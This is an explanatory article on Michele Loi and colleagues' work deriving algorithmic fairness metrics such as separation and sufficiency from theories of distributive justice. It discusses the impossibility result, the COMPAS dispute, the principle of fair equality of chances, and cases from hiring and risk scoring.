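# Michele Loi on deriving algorithmic fairness metrics from theories of distributive justice

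## What problem is Michele Loi's work on fairness metrics meant to solve?

Group fairness metrics are statistics that developers and auditors compare across social groups, such as sexes or races, to judge whether a decision rule is fair to them. Such a rule, like a bank's cut-off for granting loans or a court's cut-off for granting bail, usually relies on a prediction of what a person will do. A rule that passes one metric will often fail another. Since 2018, the philosopher Michele Loi has argued, with computer scientists and other philosophers, that every metric rests on a moral view about who deserves what. They argue that whoever is responsible for a decision rule should state that view first and then derive the metric from it.

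According to European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Michele LOI*, Loi earned a doctorate in political theory at LUISS University in Rome, then held research posts at institutions including ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich. The University of Zurich's *Dr. Michele Loi* lists him as principal investigator for philosophy on a project about fairness trade-offs in predictive analytics. His 2022 and 2023 papers list his affiliation as the Politecnico di Milano. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, lists him as Senior Research Advisor in its *Media resources*. The Org's *Michele Loi* also lists him as an adjunct professor at the University of Milan, where he teaches AI, ethics and law.

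### Three metrics and an exam

Three symbols are enough to define the main metrics in this debate. G is the group a person belongs to. Y is the true outcome that the rule is meant to predict, with Y = 1 if the person has it and Y = 0 if not. D is the decision, with D = 1 for a positive decision, such as granting a loan or a good grade. The letters a and b stand for any two groups.

Statistical parity, also known as independence, holds when all groups receive positive decisions at the same rate:

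P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

The true outcome plays no part in this. Separation, or equalized odds, brings it in. It holds when people with the same true outcome receive positive decisions at the same rate, whatever their group:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Sufficiency, or predictive value parity, turns separation around. It holds when people who receive the same decision have the true outcome at the same rate, whatever their group:

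P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, G = b), for d = 0 and d = 1

A decent decision rule may meet only one of the last two conditions, even though they look very similar. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) show how widely the two can diverge in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, using an example adapted from the philosopher Robert Long. A course has 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, and each hands in one paper. Every paper objectively deserves either an A or a B. The teacher follows the grades recommended by a moderately fallible algorithm. A second, perfectly accurate test then reveals what each paper deserved.

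| | Deserved an A | Deserved a B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhists who got an A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Buddhists who got a B | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Muslims who got an A | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Muslims who got a B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Statistical parity fails, since 1% of Buddhists and 99% of Muslims got an A. Sufficiency holds exactly, because grades are equally reliable in both groups. Two of the three Buddhists with an A deserved it, as did 200 of the 300 Muslims with an A, and the B grades are also right two times in three in both groups. Once we know a student's grade, knowing their religion doesn't help us judge how likely the grade is to be right.

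Separation, however, fails about as badly as it can. Only 2 of the 102 papers by Buddhists that deserved an A got one, compared with 200 of the 201 by Muslims. Weak papers were graded just as unequally. An A went to 1 of the 201 by Buddhists and to 100 of the 102 by Muslims.

### The impossibility result

One might hope that a better algorithm could satisfy both conditions. In general it can't, and a line of algebra is enough to see why. Write p for a group's base rate, which is the share of the group that has the true outcome (here, the share of students whose papers deserved an A). The true positive rate is the share of deserving papers that get an A, and the false positive rate is the share of undeserving papers that get one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an A is correct are

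p / (1 − p) × true positive rate / false positive rate

If separation holds, the second fraction is the same for every group, but the first differs if the base rates do. The products then differ too, so an A means different things for different groups, and sufficiency fails. The exception is when the false positive rate is zero and a matching condition holds for the B grades, which means the grader makes no mistakes.

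The exam's base rates differ, with 102 of 303 Buddhists and 201 of 303 Muslims deserving an A. Suppose a new algorithm gives an A to 80% of the deserving papers and 20% of the others in both groups. Separation now holds, but any unfairness has moved to the reliability of the grade. An A is correct about 67% of the time for a Buddhist and about 89% of the time for a Muslim, so an employer reading the transcripts would have a statistical reason to discount the Buddhist's grade.

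Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, 2016) and Chouldechova (*Fair prediction with disparate impact*, 2017) proved versions of the result that separation and sufficiency can both hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Statistical parity is no easier to combine with the other two. A flawless grader satisfies both separation and sufficiency but would violate statistical parity by giving an A to 102 Buddhists and 201 Muslims.

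The theorem came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, so critics could say that the tool violated separation and defenders could say that it satisfied sufficiency, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*.

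### Why mathematics cannot make the choice

The impossibility result establishes which properties a decision rule can have at once, but it gives no reason to prefer one property to another. Accuracy doesn't settle the choice in the exam example either, because the grader is right about 202 of 303 papers in each group. Greater accuracy would reduce the conflict, but some would remain unless the grading were perfect or the groups had equal base rates.

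The old maxim that fairness means treating like cases alike does not settle which metric to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides of the COMPAS dispute can accept it. The answer depends on what makes two cases alike. If two students are alike because their papers were equally good, they should have had the same chance of an A, and the maxim leads to separation. If they are alike because they hold the same grade, that grade should be equally good evidence about both of them, and the maxim leads to sufficiency. Choosing between the metrics therefore means choosing between two kinds of likeness, which is openly a moral choice. The encyclopedia criticizes the whole literature for having "a hole at its very center", because its contributors have seldom said what they take fairness to require.

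Some philosophers have proposed a single answer for all cases. Brian Hedden argues that, of the familiar statistical conditions, fairness requires only a form of sufficiency, because a risk score should support the same conclusion about everyone who receives it. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King start from the idea that a decision-maker should care equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. Ben Green and Lily Hu doubt that the theorem matters so much, since in their view it shows that certain statistics are incompatible, not that fairness is impossible.

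Loi's position differs from all of these. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), which Loi wrote with Heidari, Gummadi and a fourth author, recommends no metric in general, on the grounds that each one carries its own moral assumptions about the people whom the decisions affect, and so suits some settings and not others. Loi and colleagues take the same position in 2023 and add that the right answer may often be neither separation nor sufficiency. They consider this a useful result rather than a failure of the theory, because it is worth knowing when a metric has no moral backing in a given setting.

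Some critics, including Long and Hedden, would drop separation altogether. Loi and colleagues reply that these critics have only found fair algorithms that violate separation between groups that aren't socially salient, such as people born on odd-numbered days. A group is socially salient if perceived membership in it shapes social life in many settings, as it does for religions and races. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether separation matters between salient groups. Explaining why it should matter between religions or races, but not between groups defined by birthday, requires a theory of who is owed what.

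### The philosophy behind the metrics

Such theories belong to distributive justice, the part of political philosophy that asks how a society should share out benefits and burdens. It applies to decision rules because they distribute benefits and burdens whether or not anyone intends them to. A bank may want only to make money, but its lending rule still determines who gets a mortgage. In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022) sort theories of justice by their answers to a few questions: what a society ultimately distributes, between whom, which subgroups one should compare, and how the distribution should go.

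The last question has several well-known answers. A strict egalitarian wants equal shares. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms of the modern debate, held that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Economists often express this idea as maximin, the rule that the smallest share should be as large as possible. Others think everybody should have enough, and that inequality above that line is not unjust. All three metrics above require equality between groups, so anyone who holds either of the last two views has some reason to be suspicious of them.

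Equality of opportunity, by contrast, allows people's prospects to vary with things that justify inequality, such as merit, but not with arbitrary circumstances, such as the family they were born into. Its least demanding form, which Heidari and colleagues call formal equality of opportunity, requires only that positions be open to all applicants and that selectors consider only relevant qualifications. An algorithm meets that standard if its developers remove race and sex from the data. Meeting it achieves little if prejudice has already kept women out of universities, because a rule that ignores sex will still reject them for lacking a degree.

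Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity goes further. It requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects of reaching desirable positions, whatever their social background. Economists have generalized this principle by dividing everything that affects a person's results into "effort", the factors that can justify inequality (including talent, in the Rawlsian version), and "circumstance", the factors that cannot. The principle holds when people with equal effort face the same distribution of results whatever their circumstance.

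Luck egalitarians object that this relies too much on measured effort. They consider inequality unjust when it stems from luck and acceptable when it stems from choices for which people are responsible. A person's circumstances also influence how much effort that person shows, so some of the measured effort is itself due to luck. The economist John Roemer proposed correcting for this by measuring effort by a person's rank among people in the same circumstance.

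Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Education counts as effort here, and gender as circumstance. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity gives Alice and Bob the same prospects because they have the same education. Roemer's version compares applicants within each gender, Alice with Anna and Ben with Bob. Alice and Ben each rank first in their group, so they should have the same prospects. Alice may then get a better job than Bob despite their equal education. Which result seems right depends on whether one thinks five years of education were harder for Alice to get than for Bob, which cannot be determined from their school records.

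So two people can both believe in equal opportunity and still disagree about which applicants are equals, much as the two sides of the COMPAS dispute disagreed about which defendants were alike. Reuben Binns's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017, published in conference proceedings in 2018) argues that "fairness" in machine learning is a placeholder for several distinct egalitarian ideas, which philosophers had debated for decades before computer scientists began to write formulas for them. Binns mainly diagnoses the problem. Loi and his co-authors also wanted a procedure that takes a moral view as input and returns the metric that fits it, if there is one.

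### The main papers

Loi is often not the first author. Among the main papers are these:

- 2018: Heidari and colleagues map existing metrics onto economic models of equality of opportunity, in a paper that appeared at the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in 2019.
- 2022: Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, a preprint with Loi and Christoph Heitz, connect group metrics to a wider range of theories of justice.
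- 2022: *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, a preprint by Hertweck, Baumann, Loi, Eleonora Viganò and Heitz, weighs fairness against the decision-maker's own goals.
- 2023: Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, published in *Res Publica*, deny that metrics of this kind equalise the chances of individual people.
- 2023: Loi and colleagues publish the principle of fair equality of chances in *Economics & Philosophy*, four years after they first posted it.
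- 2024: *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, at the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, revises the link between fairness metrics and distributive justice.

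## How can a fairness metric be derived from a principle of equal opportunity?

To check a principle of equal opportunity against data, we need a way to tell which people have equal claims and a measure of what each of them gets. Heidari and colleagues found both in the distinction economists draw between effort and circumstance. They treat the predictive model as the policy to be assessed, and features that people should not be held responsible for, such as race or postcode, as circumstance. In place of effort, they use what they call effort-based utility, the benefit a person should receive based only on the remaining features.

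The running example is a business owner who lets an algorithm set salaries. An employee's effort-based utility is the salary that her education and experience warrant, and her actual utility is the salary she gets. Her advantage is her actual utility minus her effort-based utility, so it is positive if the algorithm overpays her. Real algorithms make mistakes, so they constantly create advantages and disadvantages. Equal opportunity requires that people with the same effort-based utility have the same prospect of an advantage, whatever their group.

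Heidari and colleagues leave it to stakeholders and experts in the field to decide which features belong on which side, and note that Roemer wanted societies to decide this democratically.

### Deriving separation

Write M for effort-based utility (what the person merits) and A for actual utility. Heidari and colleagues take their formula for Rawls's version of equal opportunity from work that Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy (2009), in *Equality of opportunity and luck*, applied to incomes in France. It compares people with the same M:

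P(A − M ≤ u | M = m, G = a) = P(A − M ≤ u | M = m, G = b), for every u and m

Roemer's luck egalitarian version instead compares people who have the same rank in M within their own group, as Alice and Ben did.

To get separation from the Rawlsian formula, assume that the decision is itself the benefit (A = D) and that the true outcome settles what a person merits (M = Y). Substituting gives

P(D − Y ≤ u | Y = y, G = a) = P(D − Y ≤ u | Y = y, G = b)

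Everyone on both sides has the same true outcome y, so y can move across the inequality:

P(D ≤ u + y | Y = y, G = a) = P(D ≤ u + y | Y = y, G = b)

Since D is always 0 or 1, this holds for every u exactly when separation holds.

The proof is sound, but the last step makes the subtraction look idle. Once M is fixed, taking it away from A shifts everybody's result by the same amount, so two groups have equal prospects of A − M exactly when they have equal prospects of A. The thought that an algorithm distributes advantages through its errors may explain why one would care about the metric. It has no effect on which metric comes out. That depends entirely on what one puts in for M and A. (Subtraction does matter if one averages over people with different merits, as Heidari and colleagues do in a maximin measure that they propose in the same paper.)

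The mapping produces four metrics. One is accuracy parity, which holds when the average error is the same in every group.

| Metric | What a person merits (M) | What a person gets (A) | Version of equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | The same for everyone | The squared error, (D − Y)² | Rawlsian |
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | The decision, D | Rawlsian |
| Separation | The true outcome, Y | The decision, D | Rawlsian |
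| Sufficiency | The decision, D | The true outcome, Y | Luck egalitarian |

Anyone who uses separation on these grounds must accept that all people with the same true outcome merit the same treatment. Heidari and colleagues warn that this is often false, because past injustice can shape the outcomes themselves. A borrower who defaulted because a prejudiced employer fired her has the same label in the bank's records as one who gambled the money away. They criticize accuracy parity more strongly, because it does not distinguish between an employee whom the algorithm overpays and one whom it underpays.

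Their illustration of statistical parity is mistaken. They imagine an invasive medical examination that benefits people who have a disease and harms people who do not, and suppose that all patients merit the same, maximal benefit. But the benefit a patient gets then depends on whether D matches Y, not on D alone. Suppose that 10% of one group and 20% of another have the disease, and that a perfect test sends exactly those people for examination. By their own account, a perfect predictor gives every patient what he or she merits, yet statistical parity fails here. The example supports accuracy parity, according to their own table. Statistical parity needs a benefit that is equally good for everyone who receives it, whatever their true outcome.

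### Sufficiency and the trouble with ranks

Sufficiency reverses the roles of the decision and the true outcome, so the predicted label now determines what a person merits. Heidari and colleagues' reading of Rawls rules this out, because it requires that merit not depend on the model being evaluated. Roemer's version allows it, because ranking people within their own group is meant to cancel out any effect the model or their circumstances had on the group as a whole. The proof then takes there to be only two ranks, because a yes-or-no prediction has only two values, and replaces "same rank" with "same predicted label".

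That replacement fails in most cases. Suppose the model gives a positive prediction to 30% of one group and 60% of another. The median person in the first group then has a negative prediction, and the median person in the second has a positive one. Roemer's rule treats these two people as equals because each ranks above half of their group. Sufficiency doesn't compare them, because it only compares people with the same prediction. Matching people by rank and matching them by label give the same pairs only if statistical parity already holds, meaning that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate.

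Taken literally, Roemer's rule would be far stricter here than sufficiency, because only a perfect predictor would satisfy it. If ties between people with the same label are broken at random, everyone between the 40th and 70th percentiles has a negative prediction in the first group and a positive one in the second. Y − D is either 0 or 1 for a negative prediction, and either −1 or 0 for a positive one. The two distributions can match only if Y − D is always 0 in both groups, so the model must make no mistakes about these people. Comparing the remaining ranks extends the result to everyone else.

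The proof would work if we stipulated that all positives share the top rank and all negatives the bottom one. But Roemer used ranks to correct for differences between groups, and they would no longer do so. The result would be the Rawlsian formula with M = D, without the rule that merit must not depend on the model. So the link between sufficiency and luck egalitarianism is much weaker than the table suggests.

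Heidari and colleagues offer two examples on the separate question of whether a prediction can ever settle what someone merits. The first is that the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they run, whether or not they crash, because which of them crash is a matter of chance. The second is an online course with a hard oral exam, where a student who fails must wait a year to try again. To help students choose when to take the exam, an algorithm predicts "pass" or "fail" for each of them from how they have worked through the material. Passing is the benefit, and students are responsible for their chances because the prediction reflects how they studied. A "pass" should therefore be equally reliable for African American and Asian students.

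Both examples are good support for the claim that risk can matter more than outcome. But the risk that a drunk driver runs is a fact about the driver, while a prediction is an algorithm's estimate of such a fact. If the prediction for a student who prepared well is too low, the assumption M = D implies that she merits less because of the algorithm's error.

### Fair equality of chances

In September 2019 Loi and colleagues posted the first draft of a principle that does without both the ranks and the subtraction. Fair equality of chances, or FEC, has three variables. J, the justifier, measures how strong a person's moral claim to the benefit is, on whatever ground the correct theory of justice supplies, such as need, responsibility or contribution. The 2019 mapping had covered only responsibility. U is the benefit or harm that the procedure brings. It need not be well-being, and could be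 income or what Amartya Sen calls capabilities, the things a person is able to do and be. G is a socially salient group whose membership does not itself justify inequality. FEC holds when

E(U | J = j, G = a) = E(U | J = j, G = b), for every j

where E stands for the expected value, or average. People with equal claims should do equally well on average in every group.

Everything else that affects U is luck, and FEC requires luck to be neutral between groups. The idea comes from Lefranc and colleagues, who added luck as a third factor alongside circumstance and effort and held that its effects should be even-handed. Loi and colleagues changed its moral status. In their theory, any inequality between people with equal claims is unjust, even one due to luck, but the procedure that produced it may still be fair. If a court acquits innocent people born on odd dates more often than those born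 on even dates, the results are unjust, but the court may still be fair. If it convicts 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, Loi and colleagues hold that the results are unjust and the court is unfair too, at least until someone offers a weightier reason to the contrary.

This distinction makes sense only for what Rawls called imperfect procedures, which are meant to produce a result that can be defined in advance but do not always produce it. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure because it is meant to convict the guilty and only the guilty, whereas an election is not, because nobody can say who ought to win independently of the vote. FEC is a necessary condition of fairness for imperfect procedures, but Loi and colleagues do not claim that it is sufficient. A lottery always satisfies FEC, even when it distributes benefits without regard to anyone's claims.

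Separation and sufficiency both follow from FEC by substitution. If the true outcome is the justifier and the decision is the benefit (J = Y, U = D), FEC becomes the formula for separation, because the average of a variable that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1. Swapping the roles (J = D, U = Y) gives the formula for sufficiency. If the benefit depends on both the decision and the true outcome, FEC generally supports neither metric.

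FEC compares averages, which matters when benefits come in degrees. A group in which everyone gets 50 has the same expected utility as a group in which half get 100 and half get nothing. The formal proofs in the article's appendix use a stricter condition that requires the whole distribution to match, and these two groups would fail it. For yes-or-no benefits, the two conditions are equivalent.

### School grants and racing cars

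Loi and colleagues work through one case for each metric. In the first, a city uses an algorithm to decide which children should receive cash to keep them in school. They take the just outcome to be that the money goes to all the children who would otherwise leave early and to nobody else. The justifier is leaving school (J = Y), the benefit is the cash (U = D), and the groups are races. FEC therefore requires separation, which means that children of different races should have the same chance of a grant if they would otherwise leave early, and the same chance if they would stay anyway.

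Loi and colleagues concede that requiring separation has an awkward side effect. Suppose that 20% of white children and 40% of Black children would leave school early, and that in both groups the algorithm gives grants to 80% of those children and 20% of the others. Separation holds, but among the children refused a grant, about 6% of the white children and 14% of the Black children would leave early, so the risk is more than twice as high for the Black children. Loi and colleagues reply that breaching either metric conflicts with some intuition, and that their theory at least gives a reason for preferring one breach to the other.

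The case has a more serious practical problem. The justifier is what a child would do without the money, but the city records what the child did after it decided whether to award a grant. If a grant works, a child who needed it stays in school and appears in the data as one who did not need it. The programme is meant to change whether children stay in school. Loi and colleagues mention in a footnote that decisions can alter the outcomes being predicted, but say that their theory does not set out to solve this problem.

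In the second case, a company lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car. After a client has driven solo for ten hours, the company either recommends racing or advises against it, depending on the predicted risk of a fatal crash. The benefit is survival (U = Y). The justifier is adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that people who ignore an adequate warning lose some of their claim against whoever exposed them to the danger. Only clients whom the company advised to race have a full claim to survive, so the recommendation is the justifier (J = D). FEC therefore requires sufficiency, which means that clients with the same recommendation should be equally likely to survive, whatever their group.

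Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this moral theory ad hoc, to show that FEC could in principle support sufficiency. The theory gives no weight to the pleasure of racing or to injuries short of death, and they call it "not fully plausible". They also say that FEC would still hold if it turned out that no acceptable theory ever supports sufficiency. That is a reasonable defence of FEC, but this case gives sufficiency little support.

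The case also fits poorly with the definition of a justifier, because J is supposed to justify inequality independently of the procedure, and here J is the procedure's own output. A defender could answer that the moral rule (a warning weakens your claim) is settled in advance, even if the list of people who receive a warning is not. This answer works only if the warnings are competent, since a company could hardly cancel people's claims by warning them off at random.

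### Group averages and individual chances

In *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), the philosopher Sune Holm offers a rival account of what the metrics have in common. He starts from John Broome's theory that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, which cannot be divided, Broome thinks a lottery goes some way towards fairness by giving them equal chances. Holm reads each metric as a demand for equal chances among people with equal claims. On this reading, supporters of separation and sufficiency agree about what fairness is but disagree about what gives someone a claim. Holm thinks claims rest on true outcomes rather than predictions, which favours separation.

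Castro and Loi reply that the metrics do not equalise anyone's chances. A false positive rate is a ratio calculated over a group. Most algorithms always return the same output for the same input, so each person's chance of a false positive is in effect either zero or one, even if the group's rate is 20%. Adding randomness would not guarantee equal chances either. Take four equally large groups of deserving applicants, and suppose a system grants loans to 60% of the Black men and white women but only 40% of the Black women and white men. Men and women then have equal approval rates, as do Black and white applicants, but a Black woman has a lower chance of getting a loan than a Black man.

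The reply defeats Holm's argument as it stands, but it also limits what FEC can guarantee. The "chances" in FEC's name are those of a typical member of a group, so a well-qualified applicant whom the algorithm was always going to reject gains nothing from her group doing as well as others on average. Loi and colleagues accept this. They present FEC as an alternative to Broome's theory, which they consider far too strong to justify any of the metrics in use. They justify FEC by claiming that inequality between socially salient groups matters in itself. They support this claim with intuitions about cases and explicitly decline to give a deeper argument.

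Others have kept Broome's standard and proposed changing the procedures. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) defends randomising such allocations so that everyone with a claim gets some chance. Vredenburgh (2025) argues in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* that lotteries can be fairer than a cut-off score.

*Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (Castro, 2024) tries a third approach. Castro argues that a kidney lottery could be fair even if the laws of physics fixed every result in advance, provided that nobody who lost would have won by having friends at the hospital. The test is whether the result would change if some irrelevant feature of the person changed. Castro also notes that the usual metrics don't address people whose claims differ in strength. FEC has the same gap, because it allows U to vary with J in any way. A teacher who gave As only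 to bad papers would satisfy FEC, as long as students of every religion were affected equally.

### Gaps that group membership does not cause

Castro's test and FEC give opposite results in a case from the philosopher Fabian Beigang. A grader is worse at judging the work of young students, and one religious group happens to be younger than the other. Good papers from the younger group therefore get low grades more often. The grader does not use religion, and a young Buddhist and a young Muslim with the same paper would get the same grade. Beigang concludes that the grading is fair to both religions, and that a principle that implies otherwise is too strong.

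Loi and colleagues answer that a grader's bias against young students is also unfair to the religious group whose members are younger, even though the bias concerns age. They ask readers to imagine that 80% of needy boys and 70% of needy girls receive welfare assistance. They believe most people would still find this unfair after learning that the cause was something other than gender, as long as it was reliably linked to gender. This intuition is reasonable, especially where the link results from how a society treats women. It is weaker in the grading case, where one might think that the grader has wronged young students of both religions and that the gap between the religions is only a consequence of that wrong.

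The formula also omits a condition that Loi and colleagues set, that a gap is unfair only if the correlation behind it is a robust, structural fact about the society. E(U | J = j, G = a) differs from E(U | J = j, G = b) just as much when one year's Buddhist students merely happen to be young. An auditor who finds such a gap would therefore need evidence about the wider society, beyond the algorithm's records, to know whether FEC gives grounds for complaint.

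## Which metric does fairness require in hiring, risk scoring and insurance?

FEC yields a metric only after someone has decided what the benefit is and what gives a person a claim to it. The answers vary by field, so the approach has to be tested case by case.

### Hiring

Statistical parity has a special legal standing in hiring. Under a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978, an employer may be liable for discrimination if it hires from one group at less than four-fifths the rate of another. Vendors of hiring software often treat this ratio as a hard limit. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) ask in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* when there is also a moral reason to require parity.

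They divide the path to a hiring decision into four stages. People are born with some potential, such as a disposition to be outgoing. Upbringing, schooling and luck turn this potential into abilities, such as being good at sales. A company cannot observe abilities directly, so it measures them with CVs, tests and interviews, and bases its decision on those measurements.

Differences between groups can arise at two points on this path. "Life's bias" gives groups with the same potential different abilities, for instance when members of one group have to take odd jobs because they cannot afford unpaid internships. "Measurement bias" makes groups with the same abilities look different in the records, for instance when a test understates one group's verbal skills. The records alone may not show which has occurred. In an example from Binns, women have worse credit histories than men. That could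 be because lenders let men pay late (measurement bias) or because more women are single parents and find it harder to repay (life's bias).

Measurement bias seems unfair because people are not responsible for the errors others make about them. They are also not responsible for the circumstances they grew up in, which suggests that an employer should correct for life's bias too. But some life's bias may be just. Hertweck and colleagues give the examples of parents reading bedtime stories to their children and extra medical spending on a population with a high rate of a hereditary disease. They therefore conclude that statistical parity is required if and only if the groups were born with equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has since created a difference between them.

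Hertweck and colleagues argue that the rule is wrong in both directions. Their first counterexample is a painful congenital disorder that greatly shortens life. Pollution during pregnancy raises the risk of the disorder, which would otherwise be the same for everyone. Discrimination has left many mothers in the "green" group too poor to move away from chemical factories, so more green children than "orange" children are due to develop the disorder. A therapy given during pregnancy cures it but causes a migraine about once a month for life. A perfectly accurate test identifies every foetus that needs the therapy.

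Doctors who follow the test will treat more green than orange children, which violates parity. Yet nobody has a complaint, because those who need the therapy get it and the rest avoid the migraines. Parity would require doctors to withhold the cure from some green children or give some orange children migraines for no benefit. The groups had equal potential and an injustice caused the difference between them, so the case refutes the claim that these two conditions are enough to require parity.

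The counterexample works because the therapy benefits only people who need it. Most job applicants want the job whether or not they would be good at it, so a rejected applicant can say they would have preferred a different decision. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many other goods resemble the therapy, since a student may suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a parolee who reoffends may return to prison with a worse record. These examples are enough to refute the general rule, but they give an employer little reason to abandon parity.

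In the second counterexample, an algorithm sends rescue drones during a flood to wherever they will save the most lives. This is usually the crowded city, where most orange people live. Most green people live in the suburbs, and orange people end up ten times as likely to be rescued. The case involves no injustice or measurement error, because the groups live apart only through a mild preference for neighbours like themselves. Everyone needs rescuing equally, so Hertweck and colleagues conclude that fairness calls for parity here. If they are right, the case refutes the claim that parity is appropriate only where there is injustice or measurement error.

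Hertweck and colleagues admit that this example is less robust than the first. Suppose that the groups are equally large and live entirely apart, and that each of 22 drones can save ten people in the city or one in the suburbs. Sending them all to the city saves 220 people. An even split saves 121, but city residents are still ten times as likely to survive. Sending 20 to the suburbs and two to the city equalises the chances of rescue but saves only 40. They accept that efficiency counts too and recommend a compromise. The example also supports a different metric from statistical parity, which they set out to test. Statistical parity equalises decisions, here the sending of drones, but their argument is about equal prospects of being rescued.

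In both cases, the choice of metric depends much more on how the decision affects people than on the history of the groups. Hertweck and colleagues similarly suggest judging metrics partly by how predictions distribute utility.

### Risk scores

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, apply that idea to scores, but argue from a theory of discrimination, not distributive justice. They adopt the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, on which discriminating is, roughly, treating someone worse than another person because they belong to a socially salient group, when many acts of that type make the group's members worse off than others. Acts that stem from hostility or a belief in the group's inferiority also count. Such discrimination is prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless something else justifies it, and Loi and Heitz use "unfair" only in this sense.

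They ask whether fairness requires between-group calibration, which is sufficiency applied to scores. In their first case it does. Ann and Bob use a film service that gives each film a score, which they read as the probability p that they will enjoy it. An enjoyable film is worth +1, a bad one −1 because it wastes time, and not watching is worth 0. The expected value of watching is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

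so it makes sense to watch whenever p is above 0.5. If all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally common, a person who follows this rule with correct scores gains 0.25 per film on average.

Ann and other women receive correct scores, but Bob and other men do not. Bob loses out whenever his score and the true probability fall on opposite sides of 0.5. If a film with a true probability of 0.4 gets a score of 0.6, he watches it and loses 0.2 on average. Men do worse than women because the service gives them worse information, and Loi and Heitz count this as discrimination.

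They claim that equal error rates would not solve the problem. Men's mistakes might be films they had only a 10% chance of liking, with an average loss of 0.8 each, while women's might be films they had a 40% chance of liking, with an average loss of 0.2. But this counts a film as a false positive if the viewer would probably dislike it, even if they in fact liked it. On the usual definition, a false positive is a film that the viewer watched and disliked. If men and women like the same share of films and have equal error rates by that definition, they gain the same on average.

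Calibration also does not guarantee equal benefit. Suppose everyone likes half the films. Women get scores of 0 or 1 that are always right, and men get 0.5 for every film. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but women gain 0.5 per film and men gain nothing. So the example supports calibration as a safeguard against one kind of harm, but a fair service would also have to be equally informative for both sexes.

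In the second case, a judge uses the labels "high risk" and "low risk" to decide whom to release on parole. The underlying scores are calibrated, but the judge sets different cut-offs for men and women so that both have the same false positive and false negative rates. If men and women reoffend at different rates, the impossibility result implies that the labels cannot be calibrated between groups. Loi and Heitz assign a harm of 1 to keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended, and 0 to every other outcome. Among people who would not reoffend, the expected harm therefore equals the false positive rate. That rate is the same for men and women, so neither group is worse off and there is no discrimination.

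This depends on whom one averages over. Suppose 50% of men and 80% of women would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly detains 20% of these people in each group. The average harm is then 0.10 across all men and 0.16 across all women. To raise the men's average to the women's, the judge would have to wrongly detain 32% of the men who would not reoffend. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this problem in a footnote. They defend comparing only people with the same true outcome by arguing that reoffenders and non-reoffenders deserve different treatment, and they cite the work on FEC in support. So a view about desert determines the metric, although the argument from discrimination seemed to avoid relying on one. Their more modest conclusion still holds, because they also prove that equal average harm across whole groups does not require calibration.

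### Hedden's coins

Loi and Heitz assume that the right metric depends on what the score is used for. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) challenges this with a case in which people holding biased coins are split between two rooms. A predictor gives each person a score equal to their coin's chance of landing heads, and predicts heads if that chance is above 50%.

In a version with round numbers, room A has ten people whose coins have a 90% chance of heads and ten whose coins have a 10% chance. Room B has fifteen with a 60% chance and five with a 20% chance. Each room should produce ten heads, so the base rates are equal. But the predictor forecasts heads for half of room A and three-quarters of room B, which violates statistical parity. Among coins that land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 10% in room A and 60% in room B, so separation fails. Its predictions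 of heads are correct 90% of the time in room A and 60% in room B, so sufficiency also fails for the yes-or-no predictions, and only the scores themselves are calibrated.

Nobody in either room seems to have grounds for complaint, since the predictor has all the information there is about the coins. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require any of the metrics that the predictor fails.

In *People are not coins* (2022), a reply to Hedden, Viganò, Heitz, Loi and colleagues object that Hedden's argument concerns the wrong kind of prediction, one based on data about a single individual. A bank or a court usually predicts what someone will do from data about other, similar people. Viganò and colleagues hold that this difference matters morally, so a metric may be necessary for the second kind of prediction even if it is unnecessary for the first.

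The distinction is a good one, because a borrower rejected by a bank because similar people defaulted can complain of being judged by their conduct, while the owner of a biased coin has no such complaint. A conclusion about coins therefore need not hold for credit scores. But a defender of separation still has to explain why the bank should respond to the complaint by equalising error rates between groups, when the borrower might instead ask for a better assessment of himself.

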